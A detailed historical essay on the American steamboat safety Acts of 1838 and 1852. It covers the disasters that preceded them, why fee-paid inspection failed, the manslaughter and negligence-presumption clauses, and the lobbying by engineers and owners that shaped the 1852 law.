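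In his annual message of December 1833, President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for "precautionary and penal legislation". He argued that fatal accidents were increasing even though machinery was improving, so crews must be guilty of "criminal negligence". This reasoning is weak, because growing traffic would produce more accidents even with better machines and equally careful crews. Congress passed no law in response, although its own members were among the victims of steamboat explosions. Voulgaris counts three representatives and one senator killed between 1831 and 1838. The senator, Josiah Johnston of Louisiana, died in May 1833 when the Lioness blew up on the Red River, though the cause was gunpowder in the cargo rather than a boiler.

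### The case against a law

Opponents of regulation cited the Constitution's protection of property. Langlois and colleagues find that opponents tended to be Democrats and early supporters tended to be Whigs. These labels fit the earlier debates poorly, because the Whig party formed in opposition to Jackson in the 1830s, after the bills of 1824 and 1832 had failed. Two Democratic presidents, Jackson and his successor, Martin Van Buren, also asked for legislation. The parties differed more consistently over what kind of law to have. Democrats preferred to make owners and crews answer for accidents in court rather than regulate the boats or set up a body of inspectors.

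White connects the resistance to a wider quarrel over the federal government's role in the economy. In 1830 Jackson vetoed federal money for the Maysville Road in Kentucky, and many voters approved. White argues that Americans would let the government remove barriers to trade, as the Supreme Court had done in Gibbons v. Ogden, but distrusted it when it went further. The government's work on the rivers fits this pattern. From 1827 Henry Shreve ran a federal programme that used steam-powered boats to clear snags. This protected steamboats at no cost to their owners, whereas inspectors could order repairs or keep a boat in port.

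Many opponents also believed that self-interest was a better safeguard than any law. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce set out their argument that an owner who neglected safety would lose his boat and his customers, and that the captain, pilot and engineer had their lives at stake. The committee rejected this argument, noting that owners usually ran their boats through agents, who might judge their own success by the dividends they paid. It added that insurance reduced the owner's risk without protecting passengers, and that engineers who lived with danger stopped noticing it.

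Ownership records give the committee some support. Langlois and colleagues expect owners to supervise a boat more carefully when fewer of them share it, and they describe ownership as becoming more concentrated before the Civil War. However, ownership became less concentrated between 1830 and 1840, when the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 to 32 percent and the share with a single owner fell slightly.

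The record of explosions gives some support to each side. Langlois and colleagues' estimates imply that explosions on the western rivers rose from four in 1825 to fourteen in 1838, while explosions per person-mile fell by about 70 percent. Steamboat travel was therefore becoming safer without federal inspection, even as newspapers had more disasters to report. Congress could not have made this comparison, because nobody had yet estimated the traffic.

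Foreign experience was also ambiguous. The Senate committee credited France's strict code for the country's relative freedom from steamboat accidents. But Britain, which had very little regulation and a fleet roughly the size of the American one, had 77 deaths in 23 explosions by the committee's figures, compared with 886 deaths in 103 American explosions. The committee believed that British boats used only low-pressure boilers, so the comparison suggests that engine type and the rivers mattered as well as the law.

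Many people in the trade feared that rules would hamper a young industry. By the 1830s river towns in the West relied on steamboats for their goods and much of their news, so a rule that kept boats in port would have hurt the people who lived there. This was a serious objection to a ban on high-pressure engines, but a weaker one to a pressure test in port or a rule about boiler water at landings, which would have required some money and time.

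Redfield, the steamboat agent who called for stronger boilers, opposed federal rules partly because he thought they would relieve owners of responsibility. An owner with a government certificate could blame the inspector, or stop checking his boilers once they had passed. This is a real danger, especially when inspection is poor. The House printed Redfield's argument in his *Letter to the secretary of the Treasury* during the session that opened in December 1838, five months after the first law passed. That printing came too late to influence the vote, but it was a revised edition, and Redfield may have made the argument earlier.

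As an alternative to regulation, engineers' associations investigated accidents involving their members and tried to convince the public that trained engineers differed from untrained ones. But they could not keep untrained men off the boats, because owners could hire whomever they liked.

### Were passengers afraid?

Newspapers ran alarming editorials, and petitions reached Congress for years. Bernhardt notes that many letters and petitions signed by the "citizens" of a western town came from steamboat owners, merchants or engineers. Some owners petitioned openly, as in the *Memorial of the owners of steamboats and others, of Louisville, Kentucky*, sent to the House in 1838 about boiler explosions. So the number of petitions is a poor measure of how worried ordinary travellers were.

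Bernhardt finds no sign of unusual concern among western passengers, some of whom urged their captains to race. Passengers who disliked racing found it hard to object and moved as far from the boilers as they could. The Senate committee also thought that western passengers were slower than eastern ones to rebuke a reckless crew. When Jackson travelled to his inauguration in 1829, he made the first part of the journey by steamboat, and two more boats performed manoeuvres for the crowds. White considers it significant that the boats themselves attracted so little interest.

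Passengers may have been calm because the danger on any one trip was small. At the 1837 death rate, a person travelling the roughly 2,000 miles from Pittsburgh to New Orleans had about one chance in 2,100 of dying in an explosion. Langlois and colleagues cite David Denault's judgement that stagecoaches and ocean-going ships were considerably more dangerous. Kuenker argues that over the century Americans came to accept such danger as part of modern travel.

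White describes reports by government agents in the 1830s that many Native Americans were terrified of explosions and refused to board steamboats. He suggests that they saw the danger more clearly than others did because the economic benefits meant little to them. They also had less choice about travelling, since the government was using steamboats to move whole nations west.

### The disasters of 1837 and 1838

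Several of the deadliest steamboat accidents of the period happened within fourteen months. The Senate Committee on Commerce and Voulgaris often give different death tolls, and counts vary most for the Moselle.

| Boat | Date | What happened | Reported dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Sherrod | May 1837 | Fire on the Mississippi | About 130 |
| Home | October 1837 | Wreck off Cape Hatteras | 95 to 100 |
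| Monmouth | October 1837 | Collision on the Mississippi | About 300 |
| Oronoko | 21 April 1838 | Explosion on the Mississippi | 100 to 130 |
| Moselle | 25 April 1838 | Explosion on the Ohio | 81 to about 180 |
| Pulaski | June 1838 | Explosion off the Carolina coast | 100 to 138 |

Most of the people who died on the Monmouth were Creeks whom the government was removing from their homes. None of the three disasters of 1837 began with a boiler explosion, which helps explain why the law Congress passed covered the safety of steam vessels in general.

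In December 1837 Van Buren raised the year's "distressing casualties" on steamboats in his first annual message. He asked for "severe provisions connected with their customhouse papers", the documents a vessel needed to trade. The House had considered much the same method in 1824, when members discussed denying certificates to high-pressure boats. The method also suited the customs service, which already had officers in the ports and was one of the few federal bodies that could reach the western rivers.

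A Senate select committee took up the subject in January 1838 under Felix Grundy, a Tennessee Democrat. Brockmann's *Steamboat Politics and Steamboat Society* lists Webster, John C. Calhoun of South Carolina and Thomas Hart Benton of Missouri among its other members. Webster was a leading Whig and Benton a leading Democrat, so the bill had support from both parties. The Senate passed it that month, but the House did nothing with it for the next three months.

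Then two boats blew up within four days. The Oronoko's boilers burst early in the morning while it was stopped off Princeton, Mississippi, and many of its passengers were asleep on the lower deck. At Cincinnati, the Moselle was fuller than usual because people wanted to experience its famous speed. All four of its boilers exploded together, scattering wreckage and bodies on both the Ohio and Kentucky shores and throwing one man through the roof of a house. The next day the mayor of Cincinnati held a public meeting that condemned careless steamboat operators and called on Congress to intervene.

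Some members of Congress now wanted to ban high-pressure engines until someone could explain the explosions. Others thought this too drastic and proposed inspections, licences and locked safety valves. The Pulaski exploded at sea in mid-June, and on 7 July the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law. It required owners to take out a new federal licence by 1 October and set the conditions for the licence.

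The timing supports Langlois and colleagues' claim that the Moselle explosion galvanised the House, but the Senate had passed its bill three months earlier. The Franklin Institute had recommended inspection and certificates in 1836, and Van Buren had asked for a law in December 1837. Writers often say that the Moselle caused the law, and Invention & Technology credits it with tipping the balance, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the Oronoko, which killed about as many people four days earlier, or the Pulaski, which exploded about three weeks before the Act passed.

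A terrible explosion had not been enough to make Congress pass a law in the past. The Helen McGregor explosion led to research and a failed bill, even though the risk per mile was more than twice as high in 1830 as in 1838. By 1838 the House had a bill from the Senate, and the president wanted to sign one. The disasters probably mattered most because they made the House act before the session ended on 9 July, two days after the Act became law. A bill still waiting in the House could have died for lack of time, as the one after the Aetna explosion had.

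## What did the law of 1838 require, and why did inspection under it fail?

Congress's 1838 Act had thirteen short sections. It required each steamboat owner to get a new licence from the customs officer at the port where his boat was enrolled. To keep the licence, he had to prove that the boat had been inspected. Other sections set rules for equipment and crews.

| Duty | Who owed it | Penalty |
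|---|---|---|
| New licence | Owner | $500, and the government could seize the boat |
| Hull inspection every twelve months, boiler inspection every six | Owner and master | Loss of the licence, then as above |
| "Experienced and skilful engineers" on board | Owner and master | Damages for passengers' lost property after an explosion |
| Safety valve open at stops | Master or whoever was in charge | $200 each time |
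| Two or three lifeboats, at sea and on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain | Owner and master | $300 |
| Fire engine and hose, on the same waters; iron rods or chains for steering, on all boats | Owner and master | $300 |
| Signal lights at night | Owner and master | $200 |
| Care by everyone employed on board | Crew | Up to ten years' hard labour if a person on board died |

Half of each fine went to the person who reported the offence. The government had no officers watching the wharves, so it relied on this reward to get others to report violations. A passenger who reported a closed safety valve stood to gain $100, but he had to take his evidence to a federal court, perhaps hundreds of miles from where he was going. Crew members saw more offences than passengers did, but they risked their jobs by reporting them.

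The courts read the Act broadly. In *United States v. Jackson* (1841), the federal district court in New York ruled that a ferryboat that never left the state's waters still needed a licence and an inspection, because Congress could regulate how vessels were built whether or not they traded between states. This went further than *Gibbons v. Ogden*, which had concerned a ferry from New Jersey. In *Waring v. Clarke* (1847), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the whole Act as binding except where Congress had amended it. The amendment of 3 March 1843 let owners use some rope in steering gear again but did nothing to improve boiler inspection. The 1838 Act had required iron because rope burned through in a fire and left a boat out of control.

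Some of the rules were easy to enforce because a court could settle a charge by looking at the boat. In June 1839, for example, the government took the master of the steamboat New York to trial for $300 under the section on fire engines and steering gear, a case that later reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Stone*. The sections on boilers set less definite requirements.

### What the certificate certified

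Inspection began when an owner or master applied to the judge of the federal district court. The judge appointed one or more "skilled and competent" people, who swore to do the work impartially. After a "thorough examination" of the boilers, the inspector wrote down their age and his opinion on whether they were "sound and fit for use". The owner gave one copy of this certificate to the customs officer and posted another on the boat for passengers to read.

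The Act did not define "sound" or "fit". It set no minimum plate thickness, no grade of iron and no limit on steam pressure. The lack of a pressure limit made the other omissions worse, because a boiler's safety depends on its pressure. A 42-inch boiler made of plate three-sixteenths of an inch thick, with ordinary riveted seams, has a safety margin of about 2.5 at 100 psi and about 1.25 at 200 psi. An inspector who judged it at 100 psi could honestly certify it as fit for use, and the same certificate would still hang in the cabin when the engineer ran the boiler at 200 psi.

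The Act also did not require a hydrostatic test. Such a test is of little use without a stated working pressure, because the inspector has to know what pressure to exceed. Bernhardt finds that inspectors under the 1838 Act ignored the test entirely. Langlois and colleagues call even a thorough visual inspection without it "essentially useless". That is a little harsh, because an inspector inside a boiler could find rust or a sagging flue, but he had little chance of seeing a crack that started under a rivet head.

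Inspectors also missed things that were visible. White describes a steamboat, the Lost Warren, whose crew patched a hole in the boiler just before an inspection. The engineers did not mention the patch, assuming the inspector would notice it, but he did not.

Even an inspector who found something wrong had little power. The Act required the owner to hand in the inspector's opinion, but it did not expressly require the customs officer to refuse a licence if the opinion was bad. An inspector could not order a repair and had no right to return before the next inspection was due. Two months before the Blue Ridge blew up on the Ohio in January 1848, its engineer told the owner that the boilers frightened him, but there was no official he could take his warning to. The owner kept the boat running, and about thirty of the seventy passengers died.

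### Five dollars a boat

Federal judges chose the inspectors, though they knew no more about boilers than members of Congress did. The Act barred them from appointing anyone with an interest in making steam engines, boilers or other steamboat machinery. This kept boilermakers from passing their own work, but it also ruled out many of the people who understood boilers best. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article that draws lessons from the steamboat laws for regulating AI, attributes a shortage of qualified inspectors to this rule. Oddly, the rule did not exclude people who owned shares in steamboats.

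The owner paid each inspector $5 for a hull and $5 for a set of boilers. A boat needed one hull inspection and two boiler inspections a year, so it brought in $15. An inspector who wanted to earn $500 a year had to carry out a hundred inspections, so he had little reason to spend a day inside a boiler. Benjamin Silliman, a professor of chemistry at Yale, warned in April 1838, while the bill was still before the House, that such low pay would lead to inspectors "being bought" by the steamboat companies (quoted in Bernhardt).

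Inspection could fail without outright bribery. The law entitled the inspector to his fee whether or not he approved the boat, but he lost later fees if the owner took his business elsewhere. Judges could appoint several inspectors, and the Act did not say which of them an owner must use. A strict inspector would therefore tend to lose work to a lenient one, even if every inspector in the port started out honest.

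Surviving comments suggest that inspection under the 1838 law was often lax and uneven. Steamboat men recalled in 1852 that the old inspectors "never gave" owners any trouble, and Bernhardt reports a complaint that companies had got the good ones removed. Some conscientious inspectors climbed inside the boilers, but most made a quick, inadequate check, and some collected their fees without going to the wharf. Standards also differed from port to port. A writer cited in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes inspectors as "very friendly or very harsh". Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted a new law, and nobody seems to have counted how many boats inspectors turned away. But engineers, scientists and a court inquiry all made such complaints, though they disagreed about much else.

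The inquiry held in New Orleans after the Louisiana blew up there in November 1849 found, by White's account, that judges were seldom able to choose competent inspectors, that some gave the post to cronies, and that paying inspectors per inspection encouraged haste. David Denault, whom Bernhardt cites, similarly concludes that by 1848 inspectors across the system owed their posts to political favour and treated them as jobs for life.

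Nobody was in a position to correct the inspectors. The judge's duty ended once he had appointed an inspector. The customs officer received the certificates, but the customs service existed to collect duties and catch smugglers, and Bernhardt thinks it cared little about the results. The Act set no penalty for a careless or false certificate. It also gave no one the job of comparing explosions with the certificates of the boats involved, so an inspector could pass one bad boiler after another without anyone noticing a pattern.

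Critics later complained that every boat that exploded had been up to date with its inspections. This is weaker evidence of poor inspection than it seems, because if nearly all boats had certificates, nearly all exploding boats would have had them too. It does show that passengers could learn nothing from the certificate on the cabin wall. At the New Orleans inquiry, some people called for abolishing certificates because they gave owners a false sense of security, which was William Redfield's earlier objection to federal inspection.

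A bill that came out of a House committee in March 1848 would have paid two disinterested witnesses a dollar each to certify that inspections had been done properly. The proposal suggests that trust in the inspectors had fallen a long way, though witnesses who knew nothing about boilers could have confirmed little more than that the inspector had come. White writes that the bill became law, but Langlois and colleagues count the 1852 Act as the second boiler safety statute, which suggests that the 1848 bill failed. Owners kept paying inspectors by the visit until the 1852 Act put inspectors on salaries.

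### The safety valve rule

Section 7 required the person in charge to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, the most dangerous moment of a voyage, and to keep the steam down to about the pressure at which the boat had been running. The aim was sensible, but the limit was the boat's own running pressure, so a captain who ran at 200 psi could legally hold 200 psi at the wharf.

The rule also did not address the loss of boiler water, which most boats could not replace while their engines were stopped. In a standard western boiler, the inch of water above the flues was about nine cubic feet, or 500 pounds, and every pound of steam that escaped through the open valve removed a pound of that water. Opening the valve therefore kept the pressure from rising but brought the flues closer to being dry. The Act did not require crews to keep a pump running or damp down the fire, although the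 failed bill of 1832 had included a rule about boiler water at stops.

A newspaper made this argument against section 7 as early as January 1839, and White concludes that the rule probably caused more explosions than it prevented. His example is the Concordia, which burst three boilers on the Mississippi in September 1848, killing seven of the crew. Investigators suspected that the open valve had let the water run low in port, but the boat had left port hours earlier, which gave its pumps plenty of time to refill the boilers. Explosions per mile on the western rivers also stayed below their 1838 level in every later year, so if the rule did harm, other improvements outweighed it. No one knows how many crews obeyed the rule, and engineers who had heard that opening the valve could burst a boiler had reason not to.

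### Manslaughter without malice

The Act relied on punishment for whatever inspection missed. Under section 12, any captain, engineer, pilot or other employee whose "misconduct, negligence, or inattention" caused the death of someone on board was guilty of manslaughter. Manslaughter ordinarily required more than a moment's carelessness. In *Charge to Grand Jury* (1846), Judge McCaleb acknowledged to jurors in New Orleans that a boat's officers seldom meant any harm when a boiler exploded, but told them that under the Act an officer whose negligence caused a death was still guilty.

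Other federal courts agreed. The circuit court in Ohio applied the section to negligent navigation in *United States v. Warner* (1848), and the circuit court in New York held in *United States v. Collyer* (1855) that an indictment was sufficient if it broadly repeated the words of the statute. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), which followed the explosion of the Reindeer, the New York court ruled that a captain was responsible for his engineer's failings as well as his own, unless the engineer's authority was expressly independent of the captain's. It also treated a captain's failure to have the safety valve raised as evidence of negligence, so the rule in section 7 had some use.

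The law favoured prosecutors, but they achieved little. Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is The Latest In A Series Of Marine Regulatory Systems* reports that they brought 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and that the penalties were mostly fines. It also reports at least 70 explosions between 1841 and 1848 alone, so at most about a quarter of explosions led to a prosecution. The fines are puzzling because section 12 provided only for hard labour. Either judges were softening the penalty or the figures include convictions for lesser offences.

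McCaleb blamed the public, who he thought would accept any plausible excuse and wanted to see a wicked motive before convicting anyone. Evidence was also hard to gather, because an explosion often killed the engineer and scattered the boiler, and the surviving passengers soon went home to other states. Section 12 covered only the deaths of people "on board said vessel", so it did not apply to those killed on the levee and on two neighbouring boats when the Louisiana blew up.

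The Henry Clay, which burned on the Hudson in July 1852 with about 500 passengers aboard, shows how hard it was to convict a steamboat's officers. At least seventy people died, and every surviving officer who stood trial went free. The Act required lifeboats only at sea and on the lakes, so a steamboat on the Hudson or the Mississippi did not have to carry any. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* nevertheless infers from the Henry Clay's two lifeboats that some inspector must have thought two were enough.

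Section 12 lasted much longer than the rest of the Act. Prosecutors charged the captain of a Chesapeake Bay steamboat under a later version in *United States v. Beacham* (1886), and in 1900 Circuit Judge Day traced the law then in force back to 1838. It is now section 1115 of title 18 of the United States Code, and it also covers owners and inspectors, whom the original section left out. In September 2019 the dive boat *Conception* caught fire off the coast of California and 34 people died. A jury convicted the captain, Jerry Boylan, under section 1115 in November 2023, and he received a four-year sentence in 2024.

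### Suing the owner

McCaleb told his jurors that the only way to make an owner suffer was to sue him. White reports that Timothy Childs, a Whig congressman, had persuaded the House to adopt a harsher penalty, fining owners $5,000 for each death in an explosion. On the lowest count of the dead, the fine for the Moselle explosion would have been $405,000. The Senate struck out the fine and replaced it with section 13, which concerned evidence.

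Normally an injured passenger had to prove that the owner or his crew had been careless. Section 13 reversed this for suits over a burst boiler, a collapsed flue or any other harmful escape of steam. The accident itself became "full prima facie evidence" of negligence, so the passenger would win unless the owner could show that nobody had been negligent. This solved the passenger's worst problem, which was that the evidence was usually lost in the river.

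Few passengers sued under the Act. Langlois and colleagues attribute this to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and to the poverty of many steamboat owners, who could not have paid if they had lost. The boat that exploded was often its owner's most valuable possession. Families of the dead had less recourse than the injured, because under the common law of the period a claim for injury generally ended when the victim died. Owners who were sued could point to a current certificate and an engineer with some years of service, and the Act was so vague that this was a reasonable defence. White finds that victims rarely won.

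A passenger named King was travelling free on the New World from Sacramento when a boiler flue gave way and scalded him. The Supreme Court ruled for him in Steamboat New World v. King (1853), holding that section 13 required the owners to prove there had been no negligence and that they had not done so.

The 1852 Act has no clause that expressly repeals section 13, so Langlois and colleagues' statement that it removed the section at the urging of owners is doubtful. Congress described the new law as an amendment of the old one and kept the penalties in the second section of the 1838 Act. A court in Wisconsin was still reading the two Acts together in *The Sun* (1861). The King decision does not settle the matter, since the accident happened before the 1852 Act. Owners may well have asked for the section to be removed, and a judge might have decided that the new rules had displaced it.

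Engineers also hated section 13. In 1843 a group of them from Cincinnati complained to Congress that the Act denied them the right to be presumed innocent, which was granted to "the greatest criminal". They had confused section 13 with section 12. Section 13 presumed negligence only in civil suits against owners, and an owner could rebut the presumption only by showing that his engineer had done nothing wrong. In a criminal trial under section 12, the prosecutor still had to prove negligence.

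The engineers had a stronger complaint about how the Act divided the risk. It required "experienced and skilful" engineers but set no examination to identify them, so an owner could hire the cheapest man who claimed to understand an engine. If the boiler burst, the owner could be sued but probably wouldn't be, while the engineer, if he survived, faced ten years' hard labour.

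## Who pushed for the stronger law of 1852, and who resisted it?

Western steamboat engineers had hated the 1838 Act from the start, and in the 1840s they organised to replace it. A group in Cincinnati formed what they said was the first association of its kind and sent Congress a long petition in February 1843. Engineers in other river cities followed. They called themselves "practical engineers", meaning men who had learned their trade in the shops that built engines. They wanted examinations and licences, inspectors from their own ranks, and an end to the presumption of negligence after an explosion.

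Their main grievance was cheap competition. W. W. Guthrie, who had built and run steam engines for twenty years, described how it arose in an 1853 letter that Bernhardt quotes. When builders began putting two engines on each boat, owners needed many more engineers. Young men with little schooling learned the work in a few months, then took their teachers' jobs by accepting lower wages and promising more speed. Many trained mechanics went back to the workshops, and some who stayed had to run their boilers against their own judgement. The Cincinnati engineers also blamed captains who had bought their commands for a few hundred dollars and told inexperienced engineers to keep the water low and weigh down the safety valve. Some captains saved on wages by putting an assistant, often a boy or a Black man, in sole charge of the engine.

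The Cincinnati engineers compared untrained men to quack doctors, but said a quack doctor could kill only one person at a time. They proposed that a board in each port examine candidates on their morals and their knowledge of the safety valve, the strength of boiler shells and the hydrostatic test. Each board would follow the rules of an engineers' association. In remote places, a chief engineer with at least six years' experience would examine candidates instead. The associations would therefore have decided who could work on the rivers, and their members stood to earn more by failing many candidates.

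The engineers' associations may still have been right about the danger. James Renwick, a Columbia professor with no stake in engineers' wages, told Congress that ignorance, negligence or foolhardiness in the engine room had caused every explosion he had investigated. A skilled engineer could do little about thin plate or bad iron, so the associations favoured the hydrostatic test for those defects, but they dismissed most new safety devices as "humbug". Bernhardt argues that they cared more about their professional standing than about the accident rate, and would have fought the 1838 Act even if everyone had known that explosions were becoming rarer.

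### Owners in the West and the East

Western owners wanted a new law too. Langlois and colleagues report that they wanted the government to pay for inspections, and that owners and other businessmen pushed for the licensing of engineers. But White notes that owners still paid for inspections under the 1852 Act, although the money no longer went directly to the inspector.

It is less obvious why an owner would want the government to limit whom he could hire. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing would shift some of the cost of training and selecting engineers from owners to the government and the engineers. An owner who paid to train a man could lose him to another boat the next season.

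They also suggest that owners were caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off. Passengers could not tell a good engineer from a bad one, so an owner could hire a bad one for less and charge lower fares than his rivals. Once the rivals copied him, nobody had an advantage and every boat was more likely to blow up. An owner who went back to hiring good engineers on his own would only have raised his costs. A law requiring every engineer to have a licence would let all the owners change at once.

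Langlois and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility, in a footnote. The engineers' petition gives it some support, because it describes owners choosing incompetent men to save "a trifling sum" each month. Licensing would also have made engineers scarcer and more expensive, but owners who already employed good ones would have been hurt least.

Eastern owners tended to oppose the bill. Most explosion deaths had happened on the western rivers, so eastern owners could reasonably see it as an expensive solution to a problem that was mostly not theirs. One opponent was Cornelius Vanderbilt, who owned a fleet. An engineer who had been in Washington to help the bill along described the opposition in a letter to Scientific American (*The New Steamboat Law*, 1853). He wrote that the bill's framers had wanted to include ferries and canal boats, but gave up because "the great opposition of Mr.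 Vanderbilt and others" made it doubtful that the House would pass any bill at all.

White found no record of captains or owners speaking out against the law, and thinks neither party could risk defending explosions for the sake of business. The engineer's letter suggests some owners did resist, perhaps by lobbying members of Congress in private.

### Drafting the bill

Congress first tried to amend the old law. On 29 February 1848 Bannon Thibodeaux of Louisiana introduced *H. R. 254* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would have paid witnesses to certify inspections and, according to White, raised fines, required more lifeboats and ended manslaughter charges against captains and engineers.

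The Senate also received petitions, including one from 95 passengers aboard the Yorktown on the Mississippi, which Senator Dix of New York reported on in April 1848. Petitions from passengers seem to have been unusual, and even this one may have had help from the steamboat trade. Thomas Haldeman, who had been campaigning about boilers for years, commanded the Yorktown when he saw the Knoxville explode in 1850, though he may not yet have been its captain in 1848.

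Owners and masters on the Great Lakes also asked Congress to amend the 1838 Act, in their *Petition of a number of owners and masters of steamboats*. Such requests were not always for stricter rules. The 1843 amendment, for example, had loosened steering gear requirements.

John Davis, a Whig senator from Massachusetts, became the main sponsor of the new law. On 11 August 1848, four years before the Act, he reported for the Committee on Commerce on the petitions about lives and property lost on steamers.

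People who knew the old system's faults still hesitated to replace it. Members of the inquiry into the Louisiana explosion of November 1849 considered having a board of practical engineers choose the inspectors and set qualifications for engineers, and requiring an inspection before every trip. White reports that they thought these ideas sound and likely to prevent explosions. But they recommended none of them, because they feared that a stronger federal government would become oppressive.

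White thinks that American reformers took ideas from Britain, where Parliament had passed a steamboat law in 1846. Captain H. M. Denham, who was in charge of enforcing it, found that inspectors appointed by shipowners were too lenient. By 1851 he had persuaded the government to appoint them instead. In 1852 Congress also changed how inspectors were appointed, but it did not put one person in charge of enforcement until 1871.

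Congress began redrafting the steamboat law in 1850. In January 1851 the Senate's Committee on Commerce received a paper by W. W. Guthrie, *Communication from W.W. Guthrie, on the causes of explosions of steam-boilers*. Steamboat men met in the river cities to discuss the bill, suggested changes, and sent petitions and delegates to Washington, according to Louis Hunter, whom Bernhardt quotes.

Two of the delegates, Alfred Guthrie of Chicago and Benjamin Crawford of Pittsburgh, were presidents of their local engineers' associations. Guthrie had spent decades investigating boiler accidents at his own expense, often boarding boats disguised as an ordinary traveller to question the engineer. Crawford was a foundryman and inventor with a gift for administration. His *Memorial of Benjamin Crawford, in behalf of the Pittsburg association of engineers* (1852) urged Congress to pass Senate bill 223.

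The experts did not always agree. Alfred Guthrie had invented a system of floats and alarms that displayed warnings such as "water getting low". In May 1852 Haldeman wrote to Davis that he disliked it, and that Guthrie had ignored three better inventions, including Cadwallader Evans's safety guard. He also called the 1838 Act "a constant tax without the first particle of benefit". He was lukewarm about examining engineers, reasoning that plenty of doctors and lawyers had diplomas and could hardly make a living, but he did not oppose it, because he thought it might encourage young men to study.

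These men got jobs under the law, Alfred Guthrie and Crawford as supervising inspectors and Haldeman and W. W. Guthrie as local inspectors. Few other people knew enough about boilers to do the work, so the appointments are not evidence of a bargain, but the men were employed under the Act when they later praised it.

The engineers' associations did not get everything they wanted. Congress gave the licensing of engineers to federal inspectors instead of the associations, and it required fusible alloy. Bernhardt thinks the engineers did not realise at the time that the alloy requirement would bring Evans's safety guard into their engine rooms.

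### The debate and the vote

Robert Stockton, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, opposed the bill on property grounds. In a speech that the historian John Burke quotes, he asked whether a man's property was still his own once a federal officer controlled it. If Congress continued in this direction, he said, there would soon be little difference between Americans and the serfs of Russia. Stockton also had a business interest in the matter, because he headed a canal company whose railroad partner ran steamboats to New York.

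Burke also quotes a supporter of the bill, who thought the only question was whether steamboat men should be free to go on killing people. That was unfair to owners who ran safe boats, but it exposed a weakness in Stockton's argument. A steamboat carried hundreds of people who had no way of checking its boilers, and a careless owner risked their lives as well as his own property. Stockton was also contesting a power that Congress had exercised, with the courts' approval, since 1838.

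The House passed the bill by 147 votes to 27 on 25 August 1852, according to Voteview's *32nd Congress > House > Vote 303*. Voteview labels it a House bill, but Crawford's petition refers to the Senate bill of the same number, so the House was probably voting on a bill the Senate had already passed.

Langlois and colleagues find that most opponents were Democrats. But the Democrats controlled both houses, and the bill could not have passed without them. ProQuest's *32nd Congress* gives them 127 of the 233 House seats, leaving 106 for the Whigs and the small parties. Even if all 106 voted for the bill, at least 41 Democrats must have voted for it too, and no more than 27 Democrats can have voted against it.

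The wide margin is hard to reconcile with the engineer's claim that the bill had been in danger in the House. Its framers may have given up the ferries and canal boats unnecessarily, or that concession may have produced the margin. Congress also delayed the main rules until 1 March 1853 at most eastern ports, two months later than at the principal western and Gulf ports.

### Did the Henry Clay cause the law?

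President Millard Fillmore signed the Act 33 days after the Henry Clay burned on the Hudson on 28 July 1852, but the bill predated the fire. Haldeman was writing to Davis about "this Bill of yours" in May, and by then Congress had been redrafting the law for about two years.

The fire may still have helped the bill through the House. Most of the worst explosions had happened far from the eastern cities, but the Henry Clay burned just north of New York, and the dead included a former mayor of the city and Andrew Jackson Downing, the country's best-known landscape designer. It became harder for eastern members to treat steamboat deaths as a western problem.

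Other disasters that summer may also have influenced the House. On 5 July the St. James blew up on Lake Pontchartrain with an excursion party aboard, badly injuring its owner, according to US Deadly Events. On 20 August, five days before the House voted, the steamer Atlantic sank in Lake Erie after a collision, and at least 150 people died. If a single accident moved the House, the timing of the Atlantic fits best. The end of the session on 31 August may have mattered as much, since a bill not passed by then would have had to wait until December.

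Boiler explosions did not destroy the Henry Clay or the Atlantic, and the law covered more than boilers. Congress put fire precautions in the second section of the Act, well ahead of the boiler tests. The Henry Clay fire may have influenced that placement, but earlier fires had killed more people. The Phoenix burned on Lake Michigan in 1847 and the G. P. Griffith on Lake Erie in 1850, each killing about 200 people or more. Hunter describes an unusual run of explosions, fires and collisions from 1847 to 1852.

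### The seven hundred dead

Writers often say that 700 people died before Congress acted, but they disagree about how long this took. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the Act. Voulgaris gives the same number for all steamboat disasters between 1847 and 1852. Yearly figures for the western rivers, worked out from Denault's rates and the estimated traffic, give a check:

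| Year | Explosions | Deaths from explosions |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | 15 | 156 |
| 1848 | 17 | 129 |
| 1849 | 10 | 126 |
| 1850 | 16 | 256 |
| 1851 | 10 | 150 |
| 1852 | 16 | 238 |

The encyclopedia's version cannot be right. Explosions on the western rivers killed about 238 people in all of 1852, so explosions elsewhere would have had to kill more than 460 in eight months, on waters that normally accounted for about a fifth of the deaths. The figure of 700 may have begun as a count of every kind of accident, since deaths on the Henry Clay and the Atlantic would add more than 200. Voulgaris's statement is true but greatly understates the deaths. Explosions on the western rivers alone killed 817 people from 1847 to 1851, not counting the fires on the lakes.

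People at the time had worse information. White cites a June 1852 newspaper that put deaths from explosions on the Mississippi in 1849 alone at 600, nearly five times Denault's figure for all the western rivers. The engineer who wrote to Scientific American counted more than 500 people killed on the Mississippi and its tributaries in seven months of 1852. He may have included other accidents, but he offered the figure as proof that the new law had worked.

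Explosions per mile travelled were about a third as common in 1852 as in 1838. White concludes that Congress acted out of fear of sudden, random death, not because Americans had changed their minds about regulation. He cites the historian Paul Paskoff, who found that snags did far more damage than explosions but caused less alarm.

White also argues that the newspapers changed first. In 1848 they tended to treat explosions as unavoidable accidents, but by 1850 they were blaming the government. His examples of this blame all come from Scientific American, whose readers were inventors and mechanics, so they are weak evidence about the press as a whole.

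Lobbying seems to explain the shape of the law better than fear does. Western owners and engineers had spent years asking for rules on their own boats, while Vanderbilt and his allies were fighting to keep ferries out of the law. Yet the engineer in Washington thought ferries were as dangerous as any other steamboats, and their passengers had as much reason to be afraid.

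## What did the law of 1852 require of owners, engineers and inspectors?

Section 42 of the 1852 Act exempted ferries, tugs, towing boats, steamers of up to 150 tons that used canals, foreign ships and most federal vessels. The Act's main rules did not apply to freight boats either, because they covered only steamers "carrying passengers". The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw (2008) notes that ferries, tugs and freight boats were still subject to the 1838 Act, whose inspections had achieved little.

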